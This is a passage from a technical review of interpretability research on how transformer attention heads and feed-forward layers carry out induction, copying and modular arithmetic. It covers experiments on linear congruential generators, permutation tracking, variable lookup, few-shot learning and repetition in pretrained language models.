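The standard two-head circuit is much more efficient on an exact cycle. At the second A, it predicts B perfectly with sharp attention, while the fully refined estimate is still 0.78 B, 0.37 A and 0.23 C. Refinement is more useful when tokens are similar but never identical, such as in a sequence of rotations that never returns to its starting point. An exact-match rule would have nothing to copy in such a sequence, but Sander and Peyré prove that their estimate still converges.

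Both mechanisms work by matching content, and neither stores the length of the repeating block. In their basic form, both require each token to have only one successor, which rules out a block like AABBCC. Sander and Peyré note that their method extends to such cases if each vector holds several consecutive tokens. In their construction, the feed-forward layer only prepares the input, and attention does all the matching and correction.

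## Experiments on modular rules: attention retrieves and feed-forward layers compute

A repeating block becomes predictable only after the model has seen one whole cycle. If the cycle is longer than the model's context, there is nothing to copy, and the model has to compute each element from a rule. Linear congruential generators, a simple family of pseudo-random number generators, produce such sequences. Each number follows from the one before it:

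xₜ₊₁ = (a xₜ + c) mod m,

where "mod m" means the remainder after division by m. With m = 8, a = 5, c = 3 and a start at 0, the sequence is 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, 1, and then 0 again. It visits every number below 8 before it repeats. This happens whenever c and m have no common factor and a − 1 is divisible by every prime factor of m, and also by 4 if m is.

The sequence looks irregular, but its binary digits are not:

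| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Fours digit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Twos digit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ones digit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The ones digit repeats every 2 steps, the twos digit every 4 and the fours digit every 8. In general, if m is a power of 2 and the sequence visits every number, the kth digit from the right has a period of 2^k. This is because the last k digits of each number depend only on the last k digits of the previous number, so they form a smaller sequence of the same kind with modulus 2^k.

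A model that looks back 2^k steps therefore finds a number with the same last k binary digits. The next digit to the left is always flipped, because the last k + 1 digits repeat only every 2^(k+1) steps. To predict the 7 at step 5, for example, a model can look back four steps to 3, which is 011 in binary. Keeping the last two digits and flipping the first gives 111, or 7. This calculation doesn't use a or c. With m = 2,048, numbers have 11 binary digits, and looking back 128 steps determines only the last eight. The other three depend on a and c, which the model has to infer from the context.

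### One layer and one head

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on these sequences. When every sequence had the same modulus, one layer with a single attention head was enough. In their main example, the modulus m is 2,048 and the model's residual stream has width 768. They trained this model on 100,000 sequences and tested it on multipliers and increments absent from the training data.

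Each number was a single token, so the input contained no digits, but the model's trained embeddings still reflected the numbers' binary digits. The direction of greatest variation in the embeddings separated even numbers from odd ones, and the next two directions separated numbers by their remainder modulo 4. The more final binary digits two numbers shared, the more similar their embeddings were.

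Accuracy rose in steps as the model processed more of a sequence, with jumps exactly at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. When Tao and colleagues converted the predictions to binary, they found that more digits became predictable at each jump. Overall accuracy was the product of the 11 digits' accuracies, so a few uncertain digits made most predictions wrong. For example, if eight digits were always correct and three were at chance, only one prediction in eight would be right.

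The attention weights fit this pattern. To predict the number at position t, the head attends most strongly to position t − 2^k, where 2^k is the largest power of 2 that fits in the available context. The second-largest weight goes to the position half as far back. For position 200, these are positions 72 and 136. The head also gives small weights to positions at other distances, all multiples of smaller powers of 2.

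Tao and colleagues tested what these weights do by masking some of them in the trained model:

| Positions available to the head | Last k digits | Higher digits |
|---|---|---|
| Only the one with the most attention | still copied | lost |
| The two with the most attention | copied more accurately | still poor |
| All | predicted | predicted, with enough context |

The weak weights thus matter for the higher digits, which makes sense because one or two earlier numbers contain too little information to determine both a and c. Masking also gives the feed-forward layer inputs unlike those in training, which may account for some of the damage to the higher digits. The lower digits survive masking, which is better evidence because it shows that a single distant number is enough to copy them.

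### Periodic units that agree on the answer

The feed-forward layer turns the collected numbers into a prediction. To see how, Tao and colleagues fixed a and c and varied the starting number, so that every number from 0 to 2,047 appeared once as the correct answer at the same position. They then recorded the output of individual ReLU units. Each unit was inactive for most answers and active at regular intervals, with its own period.

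They also measured each unit's contribution to the prediction by masking all the others and converting the layer's output to logits. One unit raised the logits of many numbers, again at regular intervals, including the correct answer. Different units raised the logits of different sets of numbers, but their contributions added up at the correct answer, which stood out more clearly as the researchers restored more units.

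A simplified version with m = 8 illustrates the principle. Suppose the answer is 7, and three units each raise the logits of all numbers that have a 1 in a certain binary digit:

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit for the ones digit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit for the twos digit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit for the fours digit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
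| Sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

No unit has to identify 7 by itself. The trained units have narrower peaks than these, and there are many more of them.

These measurements explain how the layer expresses its answer, but not how it does the hardest part of the task, which is getting the higher digits from the numbers that attention has collected.

The method also works for moduli that are not powers of 2. For m = 7,776, which is 2⁵ × 3⁵, the remainders modulo 32 and modulo 243 together identify each number. The binary digits of the first remainder repeat with periods of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the base-3 digits of the second repeat with periods of 3, 9, 27 and so on. The number six steps back therefore has the same last digit in both remainders. Tao and colleagues report similar results for this modulus.

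### Copying before computing

Some choices of a and c give short cycles. With m = 8, a = 5 and c = 4, a sequence that starts at 0 alternates between 0 and 4. The training data included such cycles, which a model can continue by copying, and the models learned to do this early in training. Their accuracy on cycles longer than the context rose much later and quite suddenly. In models trained on many moduli, accuracy on unseen moduli rose at the same time.

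Copying was easier to learn, but it was not a necessary step towards the rule. A six-layer model trained only on short cycles never generalised to unseen moduli, but one trained only on long cycles did, and its test accuracy no longer lagged behind its training accuracy.

The copying need not involve an induction head either. If m is a power of 2, every cycle length is also a power of 2, so the model can copy a short cycle by position alone by looking back 2^k steps, much like the fixed-distance rule for repeating letter blocks. With many different moduli, cycle lengths vary more widely, and Tao and colleagues did not determine whether the early copying relied on matching tokens.

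Learning arithmetic can also be slow in itself, so a model can take a long time to generalise even when it has nothing to search for. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a one-layer transformer trained to multiply two input numbers modulo 113. It had memorised its training examples after about 500 passes through the data, but its loss on new pairs dropped only between 9,000 and 14,000 passes.

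### Why one layer is enough here

This success is consistent with the proof by Sanford and colleagues that a small one-layer transformer cannot solve the induction task. In that task, the right position to copy from depends on which token came just before it, and one attention layer has no record of that token. In a number sequence with a fixed modulus, the useful positions are always the same distances back, so the head can find them from position alone.

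The two tasks also differ in how much information the context contains. The proof relies on contexts of arbitrary bits, any of which the model may have to return, so the amount to remember grows with the length of the context. A number sequence with m = 2,048 is determined by a, c and its first number, which take 11 bits each, or 33 bits in total, however long the sequence is.

In any case, the bound is far too weak to exclude a model of width 768 on a context of a few hundred numbers.

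### When the modulus changes

The task is harder when the modulus varies between sequences and the test uses moduli not seen in training. For this version, Tao and colleagues needed models with at least three layers. They tried two-layer models with several widths and a range of training settings, and all did much worse. Two layers may still be able to represent a solution that training failed to find.

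A four-layer model had to identify the modulus before it could choose the right digits. Different heads in its first layer grouped numbers by their remainders modulo different values, such as 3, 4 and 14. The researchers tested these roles by replacing a head's output with its average. For the modulus 2,352 (2⁴ × 3 × 7²), doing this to the "modulo 14" head destroyed the model's accuracy on the base-7 digits. Its predictions for the other digits got worse but remained better than chance.

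Another first-layer head attended to the largest numbers so far, which give a rough estimate of the modulus. When the researchers took this head's output from a sequence with modulus 1,024 and patched it into a sequence with modulus 2,048, the model often predicted numbers below 1,024. Patching other heads sometimes disrupted the predictions but never had this effect.

The estimate does not have to be exact. For a true modulus of 2,048, the head's output was most similar to the embedding of 2,033. Tao and colleagues hypothesize that the model can use the digits to correct the error. If the last five binary digits repeat as they would for a multiple of 32, the candidate nearest to 2,033 is 64 × 32 = 2,048. A later head adjusted to the modulus, looking back in multiples of 4 steps for 2,048 and multiples of 14 for 2,352, but how the model computes the higher digits remains unclear.

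With a fixed modulus, a two-layer model could handle sequences with moduli up to m = 2³² when the researchers split each number into four tokens. The context it needed grew roughly as the fourth root of m, so a modulus 16 times larger required about twice as many numbers. At m = 2³², only one of five training runs reached and kept perfect accuracy.

Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, extended the experiments to generators that scramble each number and hide part of it before output. The model needed about ½√m numbers to reach 90 per cent accuracy, or 128 for m = 2¹⁶ and 1,024 for m = 2²². Accuracy still jumped at powers of 2, which suggests that some of the digit patterns survive the scrambling. Tao and Barkeshli did not identify those patterns and left a full account of the mechanism to future work.

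### Fetching an action and applying it

In the number sequences, attention and the feed-forward layer both help work out an unknown rule. It is easier to follow how the two layers learn together when the task lists its operations explicitly. *Learning Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought State Tracking in a Solvable Transformer Model* (Forner, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) uses a task of this kind, in which each operation is a permutation that rearranges a fixed set of states.

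Suppose there are three states. Action P swaps 1 and 2, and action Q sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. The input lists the actions and then the starting state, as in Q P Q 1. The model has to write out the state after each action, which here gives 2, 1, 2. At each step, it needs the current state, which is the latest token, and the next action, which is three places before that token. With L actions, the distance is always L.

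The model has one attention head, whose scores depend only on distance. It can attend only to the actions, and its output is a weight oₐ for each action a. A "logic module" then computes

z = Σₐ oₐ Mₐ s,

where s is the one-hot vector of the current state, Mₐ is a learned matrix for action a, and z contains the logits of the next state. If attention picks out the right action and its matrix is the correct permutation, the prediction is correct. The module multiplies the retrieved action by the state, which an ordinary ReLU layer does not do directly. Forner and colleagues show that a gated feed-forward layer, which multiplies two sets of hidden values together, can carry out the same computation.

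Three numbers describe the progress of training. A is the average share of attention on the correct action. R measures how well the learned matrices match their own permutations, and S how much they overlap with the wrong ones. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, their growth rates are proportional to

- A(1 − A)(R − S) for A,
- A + (1 − A)/D for R,
- (1 − A)/D for S,

where D is the number of possible actions. The rates for R and S share the same factor, so their ratio shows what the matrices learn.

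R and S both start at zero, so attention gets no learning signal at first. The logic module can still start learning, because uniform attention gives the correct action a share of 1/L. In the main experiment, where L is 10 and D is 32, R initially grows only about 4.6 times as fast as S, and each matrix can overlap with 31 wrong permutations, so the module learns a mixture of actions. This mixture favours the correct action just enough for attention to start shifting towards it. By the time A reaches 0.9, R is growing 289 times as fast as S, and the matrices quickly become accurate.

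The equations closely matched simulations averaged over 100 random starts. They support an order of learning in which the feed-forward part begins with a crude rule, attention then finds the right position, and the rule then becomes precise. The division of labour is built into the design, which prevents attention from applying actions and the logic module from retrieving them, so it is not a finding.

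The model's accuracy on the last state rises much more abruptly than its accuracy on a single step, since an early mistake usually spoils everything after it. For 32 states and 10 steps, the formula that Forner and colleagues derive gives:

| Accuracy on one step | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the final state | 3% | 13% | 36% | 60% | 90% |

Part of the sudden improvement thus comes from measuring only the final answer.

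An earlier proof covers a more standard feed-forward layer with a smoothed form of ReLU. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) first train this layer on problems with one action, then train attention on problems with two. Attention must find the next action by matching a variable's name, without position information. One layer can do this because each input vector holds a whole statement, including the name and the action.

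In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the trained model stayed accurate on much longer problems when the actions were rotations of a circle than when all permutations were allowed. Only one rotation leads from a given state to the next, so a correct answer requires attention to the right statement. But many permutations have the same effect on the current state. With five states, 24 of the 120 permutations send state 1 to state 2. The model can then predict correctly while giving some attention to the wrong statement, and this hurts accuracy when a longer problem adds more statements. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of correct retrieval when several retrieved items would give the same result.

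### The iteration head

An ordinary two-layer transformer, a forerunner of these models, already combined retrieval and computation in this way. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) gave it a list of inputs x₁ to x_L, an end marker, and then the states produced by a rule sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, xₜ). As in the permutation task, the model needs the latest state and the input L places before it. But here L varied from 1 to 32, so the distance to that input differed between sequences.

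The solution takes two attention steps. The first head finds the end marker and copies its position. The first feed-forward layer aids retrieval by helping to subtract this position from the current one, and the second head uses the difference to fetch the right input. The second feed-forward layer then applies F to produce the final answer.

Trained models developed these attention patterns, and blocking either one reduced accuracy almost to chance. To test where the rule is stored, Cabannes and colleagues first trained a model to copy the inputs, so that F(s, x) = x. They then retrained only the second feed-forward layer on parity, where the state records whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The model reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the data. The attention layers could fetch the right input for either rule, and retraining the feed-forward layer was enough to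 switch the model from copying to parity. In other cases, the rule was spread across the second feed-forward layer, the second head's value and output matrices, and the unembedding.

### From copying to computing

The model can copy x with a linear map from the retrieved vector to the logits, but it needs a nonlinearity to compute the parity of s and x. Parity depends on the combination of the two bits, like the pair codes in the Markov chain experiments, and a linear layer can only add a separate contribution from each. A single ReLU unit is enough, because s + x − 2 max(0, s + x − 1) equals the parity of the two bits.

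*Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) combines this kind of computation with the retrieval step of an induction head. A typical problem assigns 17 to the variable b and then asks for b + 19 modulo 59. The model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a single feed-forward layer.

The first layer performs the usual previous-token step, which records b at the position of 17. It also collects the two items to be added at the final position. The second head uses the record to find 17 and also attends to 19, which needs no lookup. It passes a combination of 17 and 19 to the feed-forward layer, and the model outputs 36, whereas an ordinary induction head would output 17.

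Several tests indicate that this last layer does the addition. The vector entering it was nearly the same whether the problem contained b or the number 17 itself. Linear decoders could read the answer from the residual stream after the layer but not before it. When Exoo and colleagues isolated the layer and gave it the second head's outputs for two numbers, it correctly added all but about two of the 3,481 pairs (99.94 per cent).

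Its hidden units are periodic, like those that Tao and colleagues found. To add p and q, a unit receives the sum of two waves,

cos(2πkp/59 + α) + cos(2πkq/59 + β),

where k sets the unit's frequency. Squaring this sum produces a product of the two cosines, and that product contains a wave in p + q. The wave doesn't change if p + q increases by 59, as modular addition requires. In an idealised layer that Exoo and colleagues use for their theory, adding up such units at all frequencies gives the correct answer a score of 2, and gives 2p and 2q a score of 1 each. For 17 + 19, the answer 36 scores 2, while 34 and 38 score 1.

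The model first learned to add explicit numbers. About 5,300 steps into training, it suddenly became able to look up variables, and it could then use the addition it had already learned. It correctly solved 99.4 per cent of problems with pairs of numbers that had never appeared in training, either as explicit numbers or as values of variables. The detailed analysis covers only one training run, although the attention patterns were the same in others.

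When a head retrieves a token to copy it, the attention map shows the prediction, and the remaining step can be linear. The sum of two retrieved numbers, however, may not appear anywhere in the context. Attention to 17 and 19 would look the same whether the model added or multiplied them, so the operation can only be identified by examining the feed-forward layer.

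## What pretrained language models show

Language models have many chances to use induction in ordinary text. In the training data for *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, a model could predict 13.2 billion of the 41.7 billion tokens (31.7 per cent) by copying the continuation of an earlier matching pair of tokens. However, a pretrained language model is much harder to analyse than the small networks in the controlled experiments because it can have dozens of layers.

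### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this difference grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats in models with more than one layer, then stayed about the same. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the overall loss briefly fell faster, leaving a bump in the training curve. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

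The researchers also compared predictions for the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel before and after the change. Afterwards, a model was better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It was worse at the first "Mrs Potter", as an induction head would be, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The timing alone doesn't prove that induction heads cause the improvement. During this period, models may learn to use one layer's output in another, which would make many other mechanisms possible. For the large models, the researchers had only 15 snapshots of training, so the coincidence is less striking. The constant score of 0.4 nats could also hide later changes, because loss at the 50th token keeps falling during training and the model may need new mechanisms to keep loss at the 500th token 0.4 nats lower.

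### Keys that include the previous token

To test the link more directly, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction would be easier to learn. They replaced each key with a mixture of itself and the key before it:

k′ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. In "A B … A", the key at B now contains part of A's key, so the query at the final A can match it without a previous-token head. If s is close to 0, the key at B comes almost entirely from A.

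With these keys, one-layer models showed the improvement in in-context learning that they otherwise lack, and deeper models showed it earlier. This is better evidence than the shared timing because the researchers changed the architecture and saw in-context learning shift with it. But the change gives every head information about the previous token, which could help with more than induction. The effect was also smaller in larger models. With the change, those models might form induction heads sooner but still rely on other mechanisms later.

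### From small models to large ones

When Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared. In-context learning in these models is essentially a sum of contributions from individual heads, so the effect of removing one is fairly easy to interpret. In models with feed-forward layers, part of a head's effect may depend on how those layers process its output. This is one reason the researchers rated their evidence for models with feed-forward layers as weaker. They did not run ablations on their full-scale models.

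Later studies tested whether larger models also depend on previous-token heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports the accuracy of three models on a synthetic induction task before and after the removal of these heads:

| Model | Intact | Without 8 or 9 previous-token heads | Without matched random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
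| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

The result for Pythia fits the two-head circuit well. The results for OLMo and OLMoE are less convincing, because OLMo could hardly do the task to begin with, and removing random heads from OLMoE also eliminated most of its accuracy.

The weights of GPT-2 small suggest that it uses the same circuit. Wang found that a single previous-token head has the strongest K-composition link to each of the model's five known induction heads. But Olsson and colleagues had also seen signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, based on Q-composition, in which an earlier head finds a previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position, and the induction head then attends one position later. This requires position information in the residual stream, which GPT-2 has but the models that Olsson and colleagues trained do not.

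In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers removed every induction head they had identified from models of three sizes and tested the models on synthetic token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance, so some of its ability to learn the sequences did not depend on those heads. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

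Induction heads are active on natural text too. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) showed 100 people passages of 40 to 100 words, repeated one to three times, and asked them to predict certain words. For one passage, the correlation between human accuracy and GPT-2 small's was 0.87 on the first presentation, 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third. The model predicted almost perfectly after seeing a passage once, while people improved slowly.

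Attention to the token after an earlier match appeared abruptly in the model's sixth layer and continued in all later layers. When Vaidya and colleagues trained a bias towards recent tokens in that layer, the model's accuracy on repeated passages moved closer to people's. The bias also reduced other kinds of attention, so the experiment shows that the layer matters for recall but doesn't isolate the effect of its induction heads.

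*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of AI models, concludes that induction becomes more complex in larger models with feed-forward layers but still works by matching repeated sequences and retrieving what followed. The matches can be quite abstract. Olsson and colleagues describe three heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that all pass their test on repeated random tokens:

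| What the head does on other text | Copying score | Score for attending to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| Copies repeated phrases | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Attends to the corresponding word in another language | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Finds earlier examples of the same category | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The last head handled lines such as "April fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. About 65 per cent of its attention went to earlier lines of the right type. The translation head's copying score is low because its output does not always raise the logit of the correct word directly. The researchers suspect that later layers have to process it further.

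### Copying tokens and copying words

Feucht and colleagues found that models use largely separate heads to copy individual tokens and whole words. Many words consist of several tokens ("waxwing" may be split into "w", "ax" and "wing"). At the position just before the word, a token-level induction head would promote only "w", while a head that copies the whole word should also make "ax" more likely one step later.

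The researchers tested this by patching attention heads in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They saved each head's output at the position before a repeated word, inserted it into a prompt where the word had not occurred earlier, and measured the probability of the word's second token. They call the heads with the largest effects concept induction heads. These heads tended to attend to the last token of the earlier word, where previous research had found information about the word's meaning. They overlapped little with the heads that were best at copying random tokens.

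They then replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with averages from unrelated text. In Llama-2-7B, the two groups of heads supported different tasks:

| Task | Without token induction heads | Without concept induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | fails | unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | largely unaffected | accuracy falls |
| Copying English words | unaffected | unaffected |

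Either group was enough to copy English words, so removing one group at a time would make both look unnecessary. Removing 32 token induction heads produced the paraphrasing mentioned earlier. In one case, Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression instead of copying it. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B showed a similar division on the word tasks, but removing token induction heads from Pythia-6.9B gave less clear results.

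In another experiment, Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept induction heads from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian. When they inserted these outputs into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese, the model produced the Chinese word for "child", so the heads had carried the word's meaning but not the target language.

Other heads, called function vector heads, carried information about the task. Patching their outputs from a French-English prompt into a German-Russian one made the model translate the same word into English instead of Russian.

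### Which heads support few-shot learning

Function vector heads are also important when a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared them with induction heads in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To identify function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over correct examples of a task, inserted this average into a prompt with shuffled answers, and measured how much it helped the model answer correctly. They used the highest-scoring heads in the comparison.

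Seven of the models had no head in the top 2 per cent on both measures. In most models, however, a typical function vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked just as high on function vector score. Removing induction heads could therefore also remove some of the model's task information. To avoid this, the researchers kept the top 2 per cent of function vector heads in place when they removed induction heads, and kept the top 2 per cent of induction heads when they removed function vector heads.

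The tests covered 19 tasks, with ten worked examples per prompt. Removing function vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy only slightly more than removing random heads. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, relied on both kinds of heads to a similar extent.

The results were different for the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, the benefit of a longer context. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this benefit more than removing function vector heads did, although the difference shrank in larger models. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies therefore comes from using "in-context learning" for two different abilities. Copying an earlier name helps predict the 500th token of a story, but it can't supply an antonym that appears nowhere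 in the prompt.

Induction heads may still have helped function vector heads to develop. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which later declined. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps models learn the more complex function vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may carry out both mechanisms, with their induction scores falling as their attention becomes more varied. The ablations are evidence against this alternative because function vector heads with low induction scores were important too. To test whether function vector heads need induction to develop, researchers would have to suppress induction during training.

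The balance also depends on how a model is built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports similar ablations in models that gain layers during training and models that apply the same layers repeatedly. Both relied on induction heads more than an ordinary model did, both for few-shot tasks and for predicting later tokens. In all three types of model, function vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for few-shot tasks.

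### Feed-forward units that respond to repetition

Research on repetitive output gives some evidence of how feed-forward layers contribute to copying in pretrained models. Language models sometimes repeat the same phrase over and over. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) looks for feed-forward units involved in this behaviour. It compares each unit's average activity in the 30 tokens before and the 30 tokens after a repetition begins, using 1,000 repetitive texts per model. The units whose activity rises most are called repetition neurons.

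*Repetition Neurons* (2024) compares where repetition neurons and induction heads occur in three models. In Gemma-2B, two parts of the network had high concentrations of both. Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B showed no clear match. Being in similar layers is only weak evidence of a connection, and a neuron may become more active during repetition without causing it.

*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, summarises causal tests in which repetition neurons often acted after induction heads and strengthened the copying signal. This order makes sense because these neurons are in feed-forward layers, which can't fetch tokens themselves. The survey also reports that neurons in middle layers tend to detect repetition, while those in the top layers tend to promote the repeated text. The evidence doesn't show whether these neurons are necessary for ordinary induction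 or only make the model more confident once it has started to repeat itself.

### Two ways into the same loop

The same repeated text can come from different mechanisms. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of 16,000 sentences and always chose the most likely next token. The model ended up in a loop in 82 per cent of cases. They then gave the model two copies of each repeated sequence as a new prompt. The model produced the same loop, but this time the context already contained a pattern to copy.

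They estimated each attention head's contribution by training a linear map from its output to the model's final prediction. A head's score was positive if it favoured the next token in the loop over that token's strongest competitor. Two heads supported repetition under both conditions. After natural text, their contributions peaked only when the loop had repeated about twice, which suggests that copying from context started after something else had begun the loop.

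Other heads behaved differently after natural text than after prompts containing two copies. One scored about 0.15 after natural text but was negative with two copies. Another reached about 0.15 with two copies but never exceeded 0.05 after natural text. Several heads also worked against the loop with copied prompts, while many supported it slightly after natural text.

The two kinds of loop also differed under top-p sampling, which chooses at random from the most likely tokens instead of always taking the top one. Once the prompt contained several repetitions, the wording stayed almost the same in loops that had started from copied prompts but varied more in loops that had started naturally.

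The model was also much more confident at the start of natural loops, but this difference is harder to interpret because Mahaut and Franzon kept only natural prompts that led to repetition. They did not filter their baseline for copied prompts, a single copy, in this way. They also did not ablate any heads, so the scores show which heads carry useful information but not which ones are necessary for the loop. In Pythia-70M, the same two heads dominated under both conditions.

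### A feed-forward unit that mistakes repeated tokens for the first

In a long run of a single word, such as "poem", some models eventually stop repeating the word and produce unrelated text. An induction head should easily predict the next "poem", because each earlier one is followed by another. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced this failure to a different circuit, which normally identifies the first token.

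Many language models direct a large share of their attention to the first token, even when its content is irrelevant. This gives a head somewhere to place its attention when it has nothing useful to retrieve. In LLaMA-2, the first token acquires this role in three steps:

1. In the first attention layer, identical tokens match poorly, so most positions attend to tokens other than their own. The first position can attend only to itself, which gives its output a distinctive mark.
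2. In the next layer, a feed-forward unit responds to the mark by adding very large values to the vector at that position.
3. Heads in later layers attend strongly to the resulting vector.

A long run of one token produces the same mark by accident. Suppose a prompt starts with five different words, and each gets 20 times as much attention as one copy of "poem". After n copies, the five words receive 100/(100 + n) of the attention, which is 99 per cent after one copy, 50 per cent after 100 and 9 per cent after 1,000. The head's output then consists almost entirely of "poem", as it would if "poem" were the first token and could attend only to itself. The feed-forward unit responds as before, and the later layers give the repeated words far too much attention.

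Yona and colleagues prove that as a token is repeated more times, the model's representation of the last copy approaches its representation of that token alone. In practice, the effect took about 450 repetitions in LLaMA-1, 1,000 in LLaMA-2, 1,200 in Mistral and 4,000 in Llama-3. Setting the relevant feed-forward units to zero reduced the abnormally large vectors for both the first token and the repeated ones. Holding one unit at its normal value after the first position kept LLaMA-1 repeating the word in the examples shown. This kind of correction changed scores on five standard benchmarks by less than 2 percentage points in each of three models.

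This is stronger causal evidence for the role of specific feed-forward units than the repetition studies provide. However, the researchers found this behaviour of the first attention layer only in LLaMA-2, and even there, some repeated words did not trigger the failure.

### What removing a head can prove

Removing a head can make it look less important than it is if other heads do the same job. Wang found that removing the five known induction heads from GPT-2 small eliminated 60.8 per cent of the model's improvement on a repeated block of random tokens, so the remaining 39.2 per cent must have come through other heads. Wang had also used the weights to identify a group of 30 closely connected heads that includes these five. Removing the whole group eliminated 94.7 per cent of the improvement, compared with a median of 1.9 per cent for random groups of the same size.

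The number of induction heads is a poor measure of how well a model copies. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. Models with a built-in copying component had only four, yet they copied random sequences better.

Heads can also change their behaviour when other heads are removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that, in Pythia-1B, the rest of the network partly made up for the loss of many individual heads in later layers. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes two ways this can happen when heads that copy names are removed. Backup heads, which previously contributed little, start to copy the names, and heads that normally lower the logit of a copied name do so less because there is less copying to counteract. A head may therefore contribute to a prediction even if removing it has little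 effect.

A large effect can also mislead if the ablation damages the model in general. For example, deleting Wang's two-dimensional subspace removed most induction but also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7 nats. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8 nats, so the worst-affected models could hardly predict ordinary text. Deleting random two-dimensional subspaces had little effect, so the chosen directions are important, but they may not be specific to induction.

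Another problem is that some heads do several jobs. Yin and Steinhardt kept heads that score highly on both measures, whichever group they were removing. Their results therefore show that large models can do few-shot tasks without heads specialised in induction, but not how much induction contributes when it takes place in a head that also carries task information. Separating the two functions would require changing only part of a head's input or output.

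Dahiya and Blondin (2026) used a more selective intervention of this kind in *Copying Before Suppression*. As in the trimming experiments, they used sentences about Mary and John in which "John" appears twice and the correct next word is "Mary". Early in training, Pythia models tended to predict the repeated name. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model was correct only 31.7 per cent of the time, even though its loss on general text was still falling.

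The researchers identified a set of heads that contributed to this error. They replaced only the information these heads took from the first "John" with information from another name, and the heads' support moved to that name. This is better evidence of copying than an ablation, which would show only that the heads affect the answer.

The effect of disrupting the same position also reversed during training. At step 2,000, replacing the model's internal state at the second "John" with random values shifted the logits by 0.92 in favour of the right name, but at the end of training it shifted them by 4.13 in favour of the wrong one. By then, another head had learned to use the second mention to lower the logit of "John". When Dahiya and Blondin copied that head's final weights into early versions of three models, the change produced 35 to 68 per cent of the total improvement from training.
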